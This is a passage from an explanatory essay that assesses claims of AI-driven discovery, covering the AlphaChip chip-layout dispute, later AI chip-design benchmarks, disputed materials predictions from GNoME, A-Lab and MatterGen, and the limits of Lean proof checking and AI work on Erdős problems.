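Goldie and colleagues mainly object that the 2023 study did not test AlphaChip as the *Nature* paper describes it. The system is meant to train on other blocks before placing a new one, and the critics skipped this pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compare that to judging a Go program that has never seen a game. On Ariane, the smaller test processor, they had found that a system without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one reached in six. They also say the critics used too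 little computing power, stopped training too early and tested 45- and 12-nanometre processes, while Google designs for 7 nanometres and below. Wires become congested at lower densities in the newer processes, so a proxy cost tuned for them may work poorly for older ones.

Nearly everyone involved has an interest in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues invented AlphaChip, Kahng helped create one of its rivals, and according to Goldie and colleagues, Markov was a senior employee of Synopsys, which sells competing software. Both sides therefore needed a test whose details they could inspect.

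### The 2025 rerun

Cheng and colleagues designed their 2025 study to answer these objections.

| Objection | 2023 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Trained from scratch only | Also started from Google's released model, which had practised on 20 TPU blocks |
| Too little computing | 26 processes collecting experience, 8 graphics processors | 256 processes, 8 graphics processors (*Nature*: 512 and 16) |
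| Training stopped early | 200 rounds | 400 rounds, with failed runs repeated |
| Old manufacturing processes | 45 and 12 nanometres | Added designs in an academic model of a 7-nanometre process |
| Commercial tool too new | One version | Versions from 2019 onwards compared on one design |

The best evidence that the critics ran AlphaChip properly comes from their results on Google's public test case, a version of Ariane. Google's published run reached a proxy cost of 0.787, where lower is better. The critics' runs reached 0.772 without pre-training and 0.761 with it.

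Their summary of the objections lists no remaining gaps, but some remain. They used the same proxy-cost weights for every process, although Goldie and colleagues had said older processes probably need different ones. They also left out DREAMPlace, which Google now recommends for placing standard cells, because they wanted to test the 2021 method. That is a fair way to check the original claim, but the results may understate what AlphaChip can do today.

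Human experts did better than AlphaChip on the large designs, BlackParrot and MemPool Group. Each was laid out in three processes, and in five of the six cases the human layout was better on area, wire length, power and both measures of timing. In the sixth, it was worse only on area, by about 0.05%. On the smaller Ariane, the human layouts had smaller total timing violations in all three processes but used more wire in two.

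These experts came from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and the critics' university, and spent less than 12 hours on each design. The study has only one expert layout per design, so it cannot show how much experts differ, or whether Google's engineers would have done better or worse on the same blocks.

The comparison with annealing was closer. Annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases. Cheng and colleagues report that AlphaChip had the smaller total timing violation in six of the nine, although the figures in their table seem to show only five. Most of these comparisons rest on one run of each method, and timing varies a lot between runs. In the 7-nanometre Ariane, for example, the total violation was 105 nanoseconds for AlphaChip and 141 for annealing. But when the researchers repeated the annealing with ten random seeds, the average was 94, and the run used in the main comparison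 had the worst timing of the ten. AlphaChip's win there may have been luck, and the study does not settle which method was better on timing overall.

Cadence's commercial placer produced the shortest wires of any method in eight of the nine cases and had smaller timing violations than AlphaChip in six. Goldie and colleagues had objected that commercial software released years after their paper might have borrowed from it. To check, the critics ran the 2019 version of Cadence's placer, which predates the paper, on the 7-nanometre Ariane. It used 13% less wire than AlphaChip, an advantage that cannot have come from the paper, though AlphaChip had better timing.

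The methods also differ greatly in cost. On BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process, AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing as annealing. At the cloud prices in the study, AlphaChip cost about $2,100 and annealing $36. The commercial placer finished in 20 minutes on eight processor threads. For a company that will make millions of chips, $2,100 is trivial if the layout is better. But the difference in computing matters for the scientific comparison, because a method that gets more computing than its rivals may win for that reason alone.

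### What outsiders have not reproduced

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study by an outside group that had reproduced the *Nature* claims. Nobody outside Google can repeat the comparison with human engineers on TPU blocks, because the blocks are private. AlphaChip could be better than experts on those blocks and worse on BlackParrot, especially because Google's released model was trained on TPU blocks and the public designs may differ from those it was trained on.

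The benefit of pre-training is only partly confirmed, though it clearly helped on some large designs. The critics joined four copies of Google's Ariane into a block with 532 macros. AlphaChip failed on this block when trained from scratch but succeeded when it started from Google's released model. Annealing still reached a slightly lower proxy cost, and took 10 hours compared with AlphaChip's 189. On a single Ariane, pre-training did not make AlphaChip noticeably faster, so the critics did not see the drop from 48 hours to six that Google had reported.

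They also tried to pre-train a model using Google's published instructions. On MemPool Group, training worked with three or four variants of the block but broke down with five or seven. It also broke down on the 532-macro block. The MemPool Group runs lasted only 50 rounds, so more computing or different settings might have fixed them. But Google's case for pre-training is that the system improves with more varied practice, and outsiders following its instructions could not get training to work when they added more variants.

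The study does not refute the six-hour claim. AlphaChip took between 36 and 113 hours on the main test designs, but the critics doubled the number of rounds and used machines they estimate were about 2.6 times slower than the ones Google recommended. Adjusting for both, the fastest runs would have taken about seven hours.

The 2023 study by Cheng and colleagues was also hard to reproduce. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for its circuit files and did not receive them. Cheng and colleagues have since published their test designs and scripts, and other researchers have repeated their annealing results. The 12-nanometre results still depend on a manufacturer's confidential process.

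### What use in real chips proves

Google's other argument is that it builds chips with these layouts. According to Goldie and colleagues, 10 AlphaChip layouts went into the TPU v5e in 2020, 15 into the v5p in 2021 and 25 into the Trillium chip in 2022. Google used another seven in its Axion processor in 2024, and the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own designs. Markov suggested that Google might have accepted inferior layouts to support its research paper. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and matters far more to Google than a paper. They say the TPU engineers took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after it beat human experts on the metrics.

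This is good evidence that the layouts met Google's requirements. A block that misses its timing or breaks the manufacturer's rules can ruin a chip, and engineers who had seen problems in 2020 probably wouldn't have used more of the layouts in 2021 and 2022.

Google's use of AlphaChip layouts is much weaker evidence that they were better than the alternatives. A factory makes a block with only one layout, so nobody measures the chip that the human layout would have produced. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can run two models on the same day and score both. Engineers may also choose a layout because it is ready sooner, even if it is no better than the human one. And the number of AlphaChip layouts that Google used does not show how often its engineers tried AlphaChip and preferred something else.

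The 2020 blind study comes closer to supporting a superhuman claim because the engineers compared several finished layouts of the same block. Goldie and colleagues report how AlphaChip scored against the commercial tools but not against the human experts, and they do not say how much time the experts had. Publishing those details, along with the final power, area and timing of each layout, would support the claim more than another generation of chips would.

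### Chip results in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models, and in chips from AMD. The models worked at an earlier stage than AlphaChip, rewriting the code that describes what a circuit does in each clock cycle. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the figures.

| Design | Reported gain | How far the design had got |
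|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño, vector unit | About 13% less area for standard cells | Manufactured and tested |
| Jalapeño, matrix unit | About 10% less area for standard cells | Manufactured and tested |
| Blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor | Up to 14% better power, performance and area | Some sent for manufacture, others planned for a later version |
| Blocks of AMD's next flagship processor | Less than 10% | Checked by AMD |

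The Jalapeño percentages are OpenAI's estimates. For one multiplier, the article reports a 15% saving after synthesis, the step in which software turns the code into logic gates that have yet to be placed on the chip. The multiplier also finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. 凤凰网科技 says tests of the manufactured chips confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that the new circuits work, but measuring a 13% saving directly would require a second Jalapeño with the old circuits. In August, OpenAI had reported that the chip does more AI work per unit of power than existing hardware and responds faster. Those measurements cover the whole chip, so they do not show how much the models' changes contributed.

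For AMD, the baseline was a design that its engineers had already optimised heavily, so a gain of even a few per cent is more impressive than the same gain over a rough draft. But 14% is the best result, not the average. OpenAI also says the work took under five months, when it would normally take about a year. That compares the models with engineers' usual pace. A stronger test would give AMD's engineers the same five months and the same blocks, with their existing tools.

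*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) is a benchmark that tests AI agents on 24 digital and 9 analog tasks, each of which starts from a specification and ends with a physical layout. Evaluators independent of the agents run functional tests and physical checks on the submissions. They calculate timing and power for the finished digital layouts and simulate the analog ones with the unwanted electrical effects of their wiring included.

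Across 396 runs by six agents, 25.0% of the final digital submissions and 35.2% of the analog ones qualified. If every agent attempted every task equally often, that is 72 of 288 digital submissions and 38 of 108 analog ones. Many failures came from treating the design stages separately, although a choice at one stage affects the next. Some agents also had trouble keeping a workable design while trying to improve it.

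IC-Atlas scores a design's quality relative to a baseline, so its results, like AlphaChip's, depend on how strong that baseline is. It handles unequal computing budgets better, because a second score tracks the best verified design so far against the processor time used. An agent that needs 24 times as much computing to reach the same result would therefore score lower. The second score is also lower for agents whose intermediate designs often failed the checks.

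A pass rate of 25% does not show whether the agents are better or worse than engineers, who might also fail some of these tasks under the same conditions. The same is true of the top score on a test that Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released in October 2026. According to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*, the best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%. Before anyone could call an agent superhuman on either test, good engineers would have to attempt the tasks with the same tools and enough time to do them well.

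## When does a predicted crystal count as a discovery?

A program that proposes a new crystal supplies only a list of atoms and their positions. Chemists may have no way to make the crystal, whereas engineers know how to manufacture a chip layout that passes their checks. Developers have still announced proposed crystals as discoveries, in one case hundreds of thousands of them.

Announcements of predicted crystals often merge four claims: that a crystal is stable according to a calculation, that nobody has reported it before, that a laboratory can make it, and that it is useful. Any of the four can be true without the others. Diamond, for example, is useful and laboratories make it, although graphite is more stable at ordinary pressure. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, argue that an important prediction should be credible, novel and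 useful in some way. As materials chemists, they would not call a compound a "material" until someone has shown that it has a function.

### Energy above the hull

Researchers usually calculate a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT). The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve directly for many interacting electrons, so DFT works with the density of electrons at each point and approximates part of how they affect one another. The user supplies a small block of atoms that repeats in every direction. The program finds the electron density with the lowest energy, then shifts the atoms until the energy stops falling. The calculated energy normally applies at absolute zero, without the effects of heat.

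A low energy does not make a crystal stable, because its atoms might have an even lower energy in some other arrangement. Take two elements, A and B, and set the energy of each pure element to zero. Suppose the only known compound is AB, with an energy of −400 meV per atom (an meV, or milli-electronvolt, is a small unit of energy). A program proposes A₃B, at −150. Its four atoms could instead form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, and the energy of that mixture is

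(2 × 0 + 2 × (−400)) / 4 = −200 meV per atom

A₃B is therefore 50 meV per atom above the mixture, and it can lower its energy by separating into A and AB.

The convex hull is the line on a graph of energy against composition that shows the lowest energy any compound or mixture can reach at each composition. Here it runs from A down to AB and back up to B. A crystal's energy above the hull is its vertical distance from this line, and a crystal on the line counts as stable.

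If A₃B had come out at −250 meV, it would have been 50 meV below the old hull and formed part of a new, lower one, which can make other candidates unstable. For example, a compound A₂B at −280 meV is 13 meV below the old hull but 20 meV above the new one. Calculated stability therefore depends on which competing compounds are included, and a candidate can look stable only because nobody has considered the compound that would make it unstable.

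Being on the hull is also a poor test of whether chemists can make a crystal. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of crystals that experimenters have reported. Only about half of those crystals were on the hull, though 90% of the others were within 67 meV per atom of it.

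### GNoME's list of stable structures

In November 2023, Google DeepMind researchers reported that their GNoME project had found 2.2 million structures below the existing hull. GNoME used machine learning to propose and screen candidates, and DFT to calculate their energies. The developers listed almost 400,000 of the structures as stable, and the list had 384,870 entries when Cheetham and Seshadri examined it. Most of the 2.2 million dropped out because other new structures lowered the hull, as happened to A₂B in the example. The developers described the result as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

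The criterion covers only the first of the four claims. It is still a useful filter, because chemists need days to attempt a synthesis, while a DFT estimate takes hours. Machine-learned substitutes for DFT can cut that to minutes, but they add errors.

### Small errors near the line

Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidate crystals are stable, and a fast filter passes 90% of the stable ones and 5% of the unstable ones. It passes 450 stable crystals and 475 unstable ones, so more than half of its "discoveries" are false, even though it classifies about 95% of all candidates correctly. If only 100 of the 10,000 are stable, the same filter gives 90 true discoveries and 495 false ones.

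A model's average energy error does not show how many false discoveries it will make, because that depends on which crystals the errors affect. If the model's estimate is 200 meV too low for a crystal that is 300 meV above the hull, the model still correctly rejects it. But an estimate that is 20 meV too low for a crystal 10 meV above the hull produces a false discovery. Many candidates are close to the hull, so a model with a small average error can produce more false discoveries than one with larger errors that mostly affect crystals far above it.

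Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark for these models, therefore scores how well they separate stable from unstable crystals, as well as their average error. One of its measures compares the share of stable crystals among a model's picks with the share among all candidates. In the first example above, these shares are 49% and 5%, so a chemist who follows the filter finds stable crystals almost ten times as often as one who picks at random. The filter is valuable, but about half of its 925 picks are unstable, so it would be wrong to report them all as discoveries. The benchmark takes DFT as its ground truth, so even a perfect score would not show whether anyone could make the crystals.

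### Atoms that share a site

DFT calculations usually give every atom a definite place in the repeating block, but real crystals are often less orderly. In common salt (sodium chloride), for example, potassium can replace any share of the sodium, with the sodium and potassium atoms scattered at random over the same positions. Crystallographers call this compositional disorder.

Heat favours disorder because atoms can be mixed up in many more ways than they can be in order. For two elements that share a set of positions equally and at random, this effect is worth

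k × T × ln 2

per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. In a furnace at 1,000 °C this comes to about 76 meV. In MgTi₂NiO₆, where magnesium and nickel are two of every ten atoms, that is 15 meV averaged over all the atoms. Unless the ordered arrangement is lower in energy by more than this, the two metals will tend to mix. A calculation at absolute zero leaves the effect out, so it can predict an ordered crystal where a chemist would get a disordered one that is already known.

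Cheetham and Seshadri found many entries in GNoME's results that put elements on separate positions when those elements would likely mix. One entry, TbSmSeO₂, separates terbium and samarium, although the two have the same charge and nearly the same size. If they mix, the compound has the same structure as a known one that contains lanthanum instead.

The two chemists also compared GNoME's whole list with the ICSD. Separating similar atoms usually makes a crystal less symmetrical, so false order should make less symmetrical structures more common in the list. The four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry, and they account for about a third of the entries. Among the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1% of structures. This comparison gives good evidence of a widespread fault without anyone having to make a crystal,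 though it cannot show which entries are wrong.

Cheetham and Seshadri then picked ten entries at random and found a matching known structure for all ten, usually a more symmetrical one. But if one entry in ten had no known counterpart, which would be about 38,000 crystals, a random sample of ten would miss all of them 35% of the time. A compound can also be new even if its structure is known, and chemists value new combinations of elements in familiar structures. They say the overall compositions are credible and expect that some entries are novel, but they had not found a striking one.

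A correct prediction may still not be useful. More than 41,000 entries, about 11% of the list, contain radioactive elements such as actinium and promethium. A tonne of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium, so a stable actinium compound is of little practical interest.

### How A-Lab decided that it had made something

Researchers in Berkeley, California, built a robotic laboratory called A-Lab to test predictions faster. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. All were on or within 10 meV per atom of the hull, and the database marked them as "theoretical", meaning they were not in the ICSD.

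Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each compound. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays for eight minutes. If less than half of the product was the target, another program used the results so far to suggest different ingredients or temperatures.

Powders scatter X-rays most strongly at certain angles, which appear as peaks on a graph. Each compound has its own pattern of peaks, and the patterns overlap when a sample contains several compounds. A-Lab analyzed these patterns in two steps.

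A neural network first predicted which compounds were present in the sample. For each target, the team trained it on simulated diffraction patterns of the target and of known compounds that shared elements with it. No measured pattern of the target was available, so the team simulated its pattern from the DFT structure. DFT tends to overestimate crystal volume by about 4%, which shifts the peaks, so another model corrected the volume before the simulation. The network then ran 100 times, each time with a random half of some of its connections switched off. The team took the most frequent answer and used its share of the runs as a confidence score.

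The second step, Rietveld refinement, estimated how much of each compound the sample contained. A program calculates the pattern that a given mixture should produce, then adjusts the amounts, the crystal dimensions and other settings until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. Human specialists normally decide what to adjust and in what order. At A-Lab, an automatic agent made these decisions. It had learned by trial and error, with a reward for reducing the mismatch between the patterns. According to Szymanski and colleagues' supplement, they trained the agent on eight patterns of a single compound and evaluated it on three two-compound mixtures.

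A-Lab stopped working on a target compound once the target made up more than 50% of a sample. The agent's objective was a close fit to the sample's diffraction pattern, and the acceptance test relied on the amounts calculated from that fit. But a close fit does not prove that the sample contains the target, because related crystals can produce nearly the same pattern.

### What the critics found

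Soon after publication, the London chemist Robert Palgrave raised concerns on X about the analysis. According to Chemistry World, the Princeton materials chemist Leslie Schoop then suggested that they examine the results together. In the resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They counted 36 full successes, two of which needed human help, and seven partial ones in which the target made up less than half of the sample. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 full successes.

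| Problem | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support a conclusion, often because it misses strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The identification is correct, but chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ has both the second and third problems. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel have separate positions, which should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured diffraction pattern has no such peak, and the A-Lab team had fitted it with a disordered structure. The size of the repeating unit also matches what is expected for a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years.

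In other cases, the X-ray test could hardly have shown whether the predicted crystal had been made. One target required tin and antimony to occupy separate positions. X-rays scatter from electrons, and the two elements differ by only one electron per atom, so the ordered and disordered versions produce almost identical X-ray patterns. Chemists had already reported the disordered version in the 1980s.

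Leeman and colleagues say researchers should accept a new compound only if known ones cannot explain the data equally well. They also object to the 50% threshold, because chemists normally try to make a new compound nearly pure. Impurities make it hard to measure the compound's composition, a measurement many chemical societies require.

The reanalysis used X-ray data reconstructed from published graphs, which are less precise than the original measurements, and it does not present its alternative fits as definitive. This limitation matters most for judgments that a fit was poor, and less where a known compound has the same formula and nearly the same pattern.

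### The correction

In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* on 19 January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues say their claims of novelty were "subject to misinterpretation" and that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They refitted the patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. The team confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. It also removed one compound that had been included in the training data by mistake. The count is now 36 of 57, and the paper's title refers to "inorganic" instead of "novel" materials.

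Misinterpretation does not fully explain the original claim. The first version stated that, to the team's knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports, which presented them as new to science and not just to the platform. The corrected version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets.

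The corrected paper also states that a partially disordered version of a target counts as a success. Under that rule, A-Lab could have made 36 of its targets without discovering anything, which resolves much of the disagreement between the two groups. They still disagree about the quality of the fits, for which the A-Lab team had the advantage of using the original data.

The remaining result, on planning recipes, is more modest but still useful. A-Lab made most of its targets without having seen recipes for them, although only 30% of its 353 attempts produced the target. Within the narrow range tested, a lower calculated energy did not clearly make success more likely. The team blames errors in the calculations for three of the failures. For example, DFT puts LaMnO₃ at 120 meV per atom above the hull, although chemists have often made it. This error probably made a competing compound, La₅Mn₅O₁₆,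 look stable. Every time A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, it got LaMnO₃ instead.

### MatterGen's showcase compound

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures, optionally with properties the user specifies. When Zeni and colleagues presented it in January 2025, they checked its structures against a large reference set of known and calculated crystals. As a demonstration, they made one new compound, TaCr₂O₆, in the laboratory. The product was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing the same positions.

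In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that chemists had known this compound since 1971. The known version has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, while MatterGen's has twice as much chromium as tantalum, but both have the same basic structure. The known compound was in MatterGen's reference set, and the training data included three ordered versions of it. The novelty check missed the match because programs treat an ordered crystal with a larger repeating block as a different structure. Protein tests that rely on release dates have a similar leakage problem.

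Juelsholt also refitted the published X-ray data. Zeni and colleagues' fit had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and affects the estimated composition. With realistic vibrations included, the new fit estimated that tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms. The proportion is 33% in MatterGen's formula and 50% in the known compound, so the sample's composition was slightly closer to that of the known compound.

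The paper's subtitle, "MatterGen predicts compounds from the training dataset", slightly overstates this evidence. Juelsholt acknowledges that nobody had reported the exact 1:2 composition, and he suggests measuring the sample again because the refit is uncertain. But metals that mix freely allow endless intermediate compositions, and someone could claim each one as new. He would count such a composition as important only if the combination was unexplored or the exact proportions gave better properties. MatterGen's compound does not meet the second condition on stiffness, since Zeni and colleagues measured its resistance to compression at 169 gigapascals and the known compound reaches 181.

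Before Juelsholt published, the MatterGen team had acknowledged the problem of disorder in its own paper and warned that some predicted iron oxides were probably ordered versions of disordered ones. Juelsholt found no other known compounds among the published predictions, so the case is a warning about one prominent example and does not show how often MatterGen repeats known materials.

### Thirty-four attempts with a stricter definition

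A better estimate of the success rate requires a fixed list of targets and a strict definition of success. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

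| Definition of success | Targets that meet it, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| A predicted structure formed and the compound was new | 3 |
| A predicted structure formed | 6 |
| A predicted structure or a disordered version of it formed | 16 |

The success rate is 9% by the first definition and 47% by the last, which is close to the definition in A-Lab's corrected paper. Someone comparing two laboratories' success rates without checking how each defines success could easily mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in skill.

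The databases also did not reliably show which compounds were new. The Materials Project marks YSnCu as theoretical, although the compound is in the ICSD. Di Gianluca and colleagues had already chosen their targets when they searched more thoroughly and found papers reporting YSnCu and two of the others.

Databases can also disagree about whether a compound is stable. For Ti₂Pt₈Ge, whose predicted structure did not form, the Materials Project gives an energy 45 meV per atom below that of the competing compounds, while another database, Alexandria, gives one 103 meV per atom above it.

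The rate also depends on the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a study by Gautier and colleagues in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed as ordered crystals at previously unreported compositions. All 16 targets came from one well-understood family, and the researchers had compared many rival structures for each. In another study, none of 15 sulfide and selenide candidates formed. The 34 new attempts used only one main method, so some of the failed compounds may form by another route.

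Researchers can now estimate the risk that a compound will be disordered before they try to make it. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to do this in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*. The network uses only the compound's chemical composition, according to the University of Bayreuth's *New Paper on Learning Crystallographic Disorder*. When the researchers applied it to databases of predicted crystals, they found that many of the crystals were probably disordered. In one database, according to the university, the vast majority of materials could have markedly different properties in practice than predicted.

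The 34 attempts provide a small check on these estimates, which come from a model. All six targets that formed a predicted structure had an estimated probability of disorder of 0.20 or less. Nine of the ten that formed a disordered version had a probability above 0.5. But a low probability was not enough for success, since another nine targets at or below 0.20 turned into mixtures of other compounds.

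### When nobody records the failures

Chemists publish successful recipes far more often than failed ones. This makes it hard to train a model that predicts whether a crystal can be made, and even harder to test it. Developers typically report the share of known compounds that the model accepts, usually 80 to 90%, but a model that accepted everything would score 100% on this measure.

Schlesinger and colleagues looked for another way to identify models that accept too many candidates. They collected 2,495 successful reactions that produced oxides containing two metals, and calculated two quantities for each. The first was the product's energy above the hull. The second was a score for how well the recipe favours the product over its competitors, where lower is better. The score combines the energy released in forming the product, how readily the ingredients form something else, and how readily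 the product reacts with leftover ingredients.

The second quantity can differ widely between compounds that are almost equally far above the hull. LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃ are 31 and 33 meV per atom above it, but their recipes score 102 and 40. The ingredients of LaNb₃O₉ release much more energy if they form a different compound, LaNbO₄.

For 96% of the reactions, the best available recipe scored below 100 meV per atom, and about 95% of known crystals are within 67 meV per atom of the hull. The researchers therefore treated a material as unlikely to be made if its best recipe scored above 100 meV per atom or if it was more than 100 meV per atom above the hull. Of 2,673 hypothetical oxides from a generative model, only 16% met both limits. The researchers then ran four published prediction models on the same oxides.

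| Model | Share of all oxides accepted | Share accepted among those more than 200 meV above the hull |
|---|---|---|
| PU-CGNF | 77% | 56% |
| SynCoTrain | 72% | 66% |
| PU-CGCNN | 50% | 39% |
| SynthNN | 14% | Falls towards 0 |

Three of the models accept many materials that chemists would almost certainly fail to make by ordinary heating. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers estimated the energies with a fast machine-learned model that tends to overestimate the stability of generated crystals.

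SynthNN, the program that had outperformed 20 materials scientists at picking out real compounds, looks much better here. Its developers had trained it against artificial formulas instead of database entries, which may have led it to reject more. It accepted 14% overall, close to the 16% that fell within the limits, but the match is partly a coincidence, since the study's figures imply that fewer than half of the oxides it accepted met both limits. It also accepted only a quarter of the 136 oxides on the hull. Some of its rejections may be right, because a stable compound can still be hard to make, but the test doesn't show which ones.

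The limits describe what usually works when chemists heat solid ingredients together. Other methods can make materials that fall outside these limits, so they are more useful for detecting an overconfident model than for ruling out a particular crystal.

Records of failed experiments would allow a more direct test, provided they include the recipe. People later made two of the targets that A-Lab had failed to make, one by heating the sample to a higher temperature and the other by regrinding and reheating it. A model trained on a database that listed both as impossible would have been trained on false data.

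## Does a proof checker or test suite remove the problem?

A program can check every step of a mathematical proof, even one that no person could have found. Programmers also check code automatically, usually by running it on a limited set of test inputs. But people still have to write the statement to be proved or choose the tests, and a mistake in either can allow a useless result to pass.

Lean is a widely used proof checker. A mathematician writes definitions and a theorem in its formal language, and a person or an AI system supplies a proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules. For example, a proof that 1 + 2 + … + n equals n(n + 1)/2 for every n can show that the formula holds for n = 0, and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The kernel checks both parts, then checks that the rule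 of induction allows the conclusion. The kernel rejects any step that does not follow, so the check does not depend on the reliability of the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind-run collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, 1,642 of which are open research problems. A solution counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it and it assumes nothing beyond the three standard axioms. This rules out "sorry", a placeholder that lets users leave a gap in a proof.

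Kernels can have bugs, and Lean's developers have fixed one that people could exploit. A proof file can also redefine notation so that the kernel checks a different statement from the one intended. The tool Comparator guards against this by confirming that the proved statement is exactly the one assigned. These checks leave very little doubt that the proof is correct, but the formal statement may still not match what the mathematician meant.

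### A definition that nothing satisfies

One definition in the collection was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 5. It required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. No polynomial satisfies this definition, even though it looks right. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients beyond its highest term are all 0, which is even.

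With this definition, anyone could prove that every polynomial with odd coefficients has a whole-number root, although x² + 3x + 5 has none. They could also prove that no such polynomial has one. The kernel would be right to accept both proofs, because the definition describes an empty collection, and both statements are true of an empty collection. The contributors fixed the definition by checking coefficients only up to the polynomial's highest power.

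The fault can also lie in the original problem. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, with a + b larger than n + C log n for a given constant C. It also requires a and b to be more than a small fraction of n. Setting a and b equal to n satisfies the problem as written. Both products are then n! × n!, and a + b is 2n, which exceeds n + C log n once n is large enough.

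The repaired version excludes the trivial answer by allowing a + b to exceed n by at most a multiple of log n. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) credits AI with solving this stronger version and calls the original statement ambiguous.

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 unfaithful statements. In 140 cases, someone had misrepresented the written problem, for instance by leaving out a condition. Another 103 came from overlooking how Lean treats mathematical objects. For example, Lean's natural numbers include 0, and subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0. Nine were syntax mistakes, and the other 39 came from unstated conventions or errors in the source.

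An audit of 100 statements, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that did not faithfully express the intended problem. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. So errors in the collection more often prevent a system from succeeding than give it a false success.

Among open problems, however, a system is most likely to prove the weakened statements. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 formal statements are trivial by accident, and that a system can prove all 20 but only five of the others. Although 98% of the statements are sound, 20 of the system's 25 valid proofs will be of the wrong statement. The same effect fills a list of predicted crystals with false discoveries when few candidates are stable.

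### Correct answers to the wrong problem

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues found a similar proportion in practice. In December 2025 they ran an AI agent on the 700 problems that Bloom's site still listed as open. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and an AI verifier narrowed them down to 212. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these.

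| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem, but the solution was already published | 8 |
| Correct for the intended problem and apparently new | 5 |

A proof checker could have rejected the 137 flawed answers. Formal verification could also have helped somewhat with the other difficulties, although Feng and colleagues say it cannot. Most of the misreadings arose because nobody had told the agent which definitions Bloom's site uses, and a carefully written formal statement would have specified them in advance. It would not have helped with problem 75, because the site had accurately copied the problem from a paper in which Erdős himself had worded it wrongly.

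The mathematicians spent longer searching for earlier solutions than checking the proofs. At one stage they had counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts looked further. The answer to problem 1089 was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. "Open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none.

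This had already caused confusion in October 2025, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" problems with known solutions. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists the ten as cases where the model helped locate published solutions. A community wiki now tracks AI work on the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports counts from the wiki for cases where AI worked largely alone and nobody knew of comparable literature beforehand. People later found such literature in about three in ten of these cases.

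The proof checker Lean accepts a proof of a known theorem as readily as a proof of a new one, so checking that a proof is new requires a separate search. Failing to find an earlier solution does not prove that none exists. Three of the 100 open problems that *Formal Conjectures* set aside as a fixed test turned out to have been settled already. Materials scientists have the same trouble establishing that a crystal is new.

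### Writing the statement first

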